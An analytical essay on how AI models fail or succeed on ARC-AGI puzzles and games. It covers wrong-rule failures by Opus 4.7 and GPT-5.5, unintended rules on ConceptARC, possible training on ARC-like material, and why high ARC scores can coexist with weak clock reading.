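A small network trained from scratch solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each puzzle, and on 58% when it had 24. Many of its failures with three examples therefore came from having too little data to identify the right rule. ARC was designed to create this situation.

### Seeing an effect and misjudging the game

Games show wrong rules more clearly because the player has to act on them repeatedly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for.

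In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By the fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the container, and by the sixth it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them. A model can likewise produce the right grid from a wrong rule, but here the next level exposed the mistake.

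GPT-5.5 more often failed to settle on any theory. In a game about reflections, it described the mirror effect correctly but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize attributes this to difficulty compressing its observations into a theory. But OpenAI's later findings suggest that the harness was partly responsible, because it discarded the model's reasoning after every move, which would make it likely to keep reopening the same questions.

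The analysis is useful mainly for its examples, because ARC Prize doesn't report how many replays showed each failure. ARC Prize had coding agents compare each record with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a special mode, because the model didn't return it in the scored runs.

### Is an unintended rule still a rule?

Some unintended rules are good ones. In a ConceptARC puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed magenta cells to black if they touched a black region connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers treat this as a substitute for the concept of containment. But connection to the edge is close to a mathematician's definition of "outside", and the rule should work for containers of almost any shape.

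Claude's rule for another puzzle is more fragile. The task is to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This works when the shapes on top hide much of the bottom one, but it would fail on a stack with a solid shape at the bottom and a hollow one on top. A rule that depends on the size of the numbers used to represent colours fails when the colours change.

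Counting all of these as "unintended" therefore hides a difference that matters when judging whether a model has the concept. It would be better to redraw each puzzle so that the model's stated rule and the intended one give different answers, then check which answer the model gives and whether its own rule still makes sense. Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules incorrect, and their main complaint is that people had assumed humanlike abstraction from high scores alone. Their results support that complaint even if some of the unintended rules deserve more credit.

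### Training for the format

Training aimed at ARC may explain part of the rise in scores. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data must have included ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers may have gone further, deliberately or not, by training on so many generated puzzles that the private test puzzles were no longer a new kind of problem. In that case, ARC would have become more like the Raven-style sets, where networks do well on rules and values close to those in their training data.

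The games could have the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but they don't prove it, because Anthropic hasn't explained the gain and the two sets of games differ in other ways.

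Astra's results are harder to explain by luck or wrong rules. At maximum effort with OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Many mistaken theories would fail on the later levels, as Opus 4.7's did, so Astra had probably worked out how nearly all the games behaved. It may have described the games differently from how their designers would. Its notes used a compact code for the state of the game, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move.

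But the number of actions measures only experience within a game. Chollet would also count earlier training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra trained on. Testing Astra on a private set with different mechanics, as Ning did with Opus 5, would show more than another run on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why clocks can lag behind ARC

In September 2026, Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while the best score on ClockBench was 66.7%. These results are compatible because the tests require different skills. An ARC solver has to find an unknown rule, but it normally receives the grid as exact digits, which don't pass through a vision encoder. OpenAI confirms that ARC-AGI-3 also sends each frame as text. A clock reader can know the rule in advance but has to work out the angles of two hands from a picture.

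High ARC scores therefore make it less plausible that models read clocks badly because they can't learn or apply rules at all. But the scores don't show that a model can apply a rule to something it sees. On ConceptARC, o3's accuracy fell from 75.6% with text to 29.2% with images, which suggests how large the gap can be, though o3 is now an old model and newer ones may have narrowed it.

Researchers could combine clock tests with ARC puzzles by drawing a clock on a 64-by-64 grid, marking the hour hand's cells with one digit and the minute hand's with another, and giving each model the same clock as text and as an image. A model that read only the text version correctly would have trouble seeing the clock. If a model read 7:45 as 8:45 in both versions, the vision encoder couldn't be the only cause.
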